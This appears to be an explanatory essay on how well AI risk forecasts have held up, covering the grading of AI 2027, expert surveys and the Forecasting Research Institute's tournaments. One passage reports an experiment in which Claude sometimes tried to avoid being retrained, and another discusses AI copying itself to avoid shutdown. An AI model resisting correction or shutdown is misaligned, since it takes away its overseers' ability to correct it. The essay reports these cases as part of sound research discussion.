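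People also quote hits and misses selectively. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, says "He got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come. An admirer could quote only the praise and a critic only the exceptions, and readers of either quotation wouldn't learn how many predictions he made. Someone who guesses the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions will get about ten right, and a thread listing only those ten could look impressive.

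In its list of authors, *AI 2027* says that Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting project and that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions "held up well". Lifland's ranking comes from scored questions, while the comment about Kokotajlo is a judgement by his own team.

### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

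In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting in January, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so AI would automate all coding around the end of 2027. The same calculation puts superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff numbers to slow, so they adjusted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

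| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months, by the authors' estimate |

The overall figure depends on the graders' choices. It is 58 to 66 per cent when averaged over categories of prediction and 75 per cent when averaged over the fifteen individual predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, which made their scenario look less accurate, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

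They had more trouble with the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They report that progress on this measure was 104 per cent of the pace their forecasting model had implied, but only 66 per cent of the pace shown in the graph they published with *AI 2027*, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw only the graph, so the lower figure is the fairer grade.

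The scenario also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. After the scenario came out, METR reported a randomised trial in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. When the newsletter Second Thoughts discussed the prediction's poor score, one of the forecasters replied that the score was due mostly to the revised starting level, not to slower improvement.

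*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment, rates the forecasters' descriptive predictions as mostly on schedule. These grades are the least reliable because the forecasters had to decide for themselves whether AI agents were "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice. They admit that one passage was an easy prediction because it was already true when they wrote it. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that nobody can grade a statement such as "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

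The 2025 predictions also give little evidence for one camp over the other, because someone with the normal-technology view could have predicted unreliable agents and rising revenue too. The camps disagree most about the events the scenario describes for 2027.

### Predictions by sceptics and other forecasters

Some sceptics have also made checkable predictions. Gary Marcus predicted that, by the end of 2025, no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a critic of *AI 2027*, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI won't be "meaningfully self-improving" and "nothing particularly scary" will have happened. These predictions also have a deadline, but they are harder to check because people will disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" or "scary". Someone alarmed by the July 2026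 attack on Hugging Face could already judge the "nothing particularly scary" prediction wrong, while the critic could call that reaction hype.

In the essay that named the normal-technology view, Narayanan and Kapoor made two narrower predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A strong enough AI result could disprove either prediction, but neither can be confirmed because they have no deadline.

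Forecasters with differing views about AI have, as a group, made errors in both directions. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, participants predicted a year-end score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. Epoch AI argues in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that overestimating the benchmark scores gives forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 did tend to predict higher scores. But someone who considers the tests a poor guide to human-level AI can expect rapid progress on them and still think human-level AI is far off. A benchmark forecast can therefore be wrong without counting against the forecaster's camp.

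### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

At a New York Times event in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". The charge is fair if advocates predicted that a particular model would cause a catastrophe and it didn't, but premature if they were writing about future systems and the date they gave hasn't arrived.

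| Date | Statement | Systems it was about | Has it failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI delays the full release of GPT-2 over misuse such as disinformation | An existing model | It wasn't an extinction warning, and OpenAI later found no strong evidence of misuse |
| March 2023 | The open letter asks for a six-month pause | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | It gave no date or probability for a disaster |
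| May 2023 | Leading scientists call extinction from AI a global priority | Future systems | It gave no date |
| 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton expects AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Future systems | Not before 2043 |

None of these is a failed prediction of catastrophe. Around the end of 2024, a safety advocate asked on X for specific predictions that had failed and received none that qualified. This was a weak search, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably agreed with the advocate. The advocate also accepted that the charge would be fair if AI capable of overpowering humanity still hadn't emerged in ten years.

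Critics have better examples of exaggerated claims about existing models. In late 2024 researchers reported an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude sometimes tried to avoid being changed after it was told it would be retrained. A popular meme account wrote that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), and warned readers "you and everyone you love might be dead soon". One of the researchers objected that the post implied Claude had done this outside a test.

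Proposed rules can also sound like false alarms. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict controls on models that took more than 10²³ calculations to train, because such models might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models that large, and no catastrophe followed. Advocates answer that proposing a precaution isn't the same as predicting a disaster, just as buying fire insurance isn't predicting a fire. That is right, but the lack of disaster counts more heavily against a warning that gave disaster a high probability. If each of ten new models has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all ten will be harmless. If the risk is 50 per cent each time, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

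Many public warnings give no probability, so nobody can make this calculation for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects superintelligence. It is therefore hard to accuse him of missing a date, but he also can't build a track record on timing.

### What surveys of experts show

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had researched or worked in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics and about ten were safety researchers. Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to try to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers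 to worry about catastrophe.

These sets of beliefs are looser than the word "worldview" suggests. Field counted two beliefs as linked at a correlation of just 0.25, so many people held a mix of beliefs from different sets.

Field also asked how familiar participants were with AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will all seek things such as self-preservation. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent had "heard of" it. In the results section, however, 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had at most heard the name. Participants who knew the concept were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks.

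Field suggests that many sceptics may not know the research. But the correlation between familiarity and people's answers is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. People who are already worried may also read more about safety. Field had participants read a short passage, in most cases about AI risk, and found no clear change in their beliefs. However, five minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that stage. A sceptic could also argue that worried people may not know enough about machine learning, because the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with its standard concepts.

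For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 risks. Voters considered the risks both more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. The two groups ranked the kinds of risk similarly. Both thought existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would be more damaging if they happened. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist.

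For the largest of these surveys, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Both camps can quote the survey, because 68 per cent also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

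| Survey | A safety advocate could post | A critic could post |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | More than a third of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster | Two-thirds expect more good than harm |
| Field | 77 per cent say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Only 27 per cent think existing methods can produce AGI |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Experts rate existential disasters as more damaging than other AI risks | Experts rate them as less likely than other AI risks |

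Every statement in the table is accurate. What "most experts say" depends on which question someone quotes and who counts as an expert. In Field's survey, for example, safety researchers strongly disagreed that people can always turn AI off, while academics were close to neutral.

Survey results also depend on who replies. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten took part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts, offering each $50, and 120 took part. Suppose 300 of 1,000 experts are worried about AI, and 20 per cent of them answer a survey, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. The survey gets 60 answers from worried experts and 56 from the others, so 52 per cent of respondents are worried, although only 30 per cent of all the experts are. Sceptics keen to correct the record could skew a survey the other way. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from his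 funder, the ERA Fellowship, and Gruetzemacher and several colleagues work for the institute that paid for their survey.

Wording can change the answers as much as selection can. AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of its extinction question. The median estimate was 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, but 10 per cent when the question specified that this happened because people couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Researchers also gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116.

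The way a question is asked can greatly change non-experts' estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction, those who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The odds group had also seen examples of very unlikely events, which probably lowered their estimates.

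### The extinction tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, whereas survey answers usually take a few minutes. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mainly on politics and economics. Participants worked alone first, then discussed the questions in teams. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to similar estimates.

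That didn't happen with AI, as the median forecasts reported by Hadshar show.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

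The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other participants would forecast, and those who best predicted the others' forecasts scored highest. The idea is that someone who judges evidence well should also be able to predict what careful people will conclude. The 20 per cent of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.088 per cent.

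Superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting one another, so the result gives the sceptics less support than it appears to. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end.

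The groups agreed more about which threats to prioritise than about how likely those threats were. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at well under 1 per cent can still think that too few people work on preventing it.

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Experts had given the actual results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad an average probability of 25 per cent, while superforecasters had given them 10 per cent. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal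 standard at the Olympiad by 2025.

However, experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, where they also expected faster change. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple program that assumed current trends would continue.

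### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test or work through a question together. The participants were eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds AI safety work, paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants.

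The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. These were usually questions that would be answered by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the changes in their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, because each group could summarise the other's case accurately.

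One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had, while the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. The Hugging Face attack didn't establish that agents could copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

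The concerned group and the sceptics both put about a 90 per cent chance on AI outperforming people in nearly all economically important thinking tasks by 2100. They disagreed on how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

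The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Concerned participants gave a 40 per cent chance, and sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being in that period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this agreement and mentions the timescale. Quoting the sceptics' 30 per cent without mentioning both the timescale and the outcomes milder than extinction would badly misrepresent their view.

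The two groups' separate disagreements stemmed from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived on most continents. One reader of the results argued that people who predict a break with history will always need longer arguments, because sceptics can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter which side makes them.

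This lack of movement also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed such projects. About a third reported that someone's beliefs had changed, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Most projects ended with a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner. The sample didn't include people whose collaborations had collapsed, so the typical result may be worse.

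### From short-term accuracy to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. If the people who forecast AI benchmarks well had also given similar estimates of extinction, outsiders could have given those estimates more weight. The weak correlation isn't surprising, since someone can be very good at predicting benchmark scores and know nothing about whether a superintelligent system would want to harm people or be able to.

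Extinction estimates are nearly impossible to score. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 per cent, for Yudkowsky. These figures may not refer to the same event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can also mean the collapse of civilisation.

Even with one definition, survival does little to separate moderate forecasts. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the tournament's AI experts are right about extinction by 2100 (3 per cent) or that the superforecasters are (0.38 per cent). If humanity is still here in 2100, the chance that the experts had the better estimate falls only from 50 per cent to

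0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.9962) = 49 per cent

If everyone is alive in September 2036, a 10 per cent forecast of disaster like Evan Hubinger's will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01, although critics will probably call it a false alarm. Only people who were nearly certain of disaster by a stated date would score very badly if everyone survived past it.

More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he does, the superforecasters will have misjudged the speed of progress again. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI this century and still put the risk of catastrophe at about one in a thousand, so its arrival alone would not resolve most of their disagreement with the concerned group.
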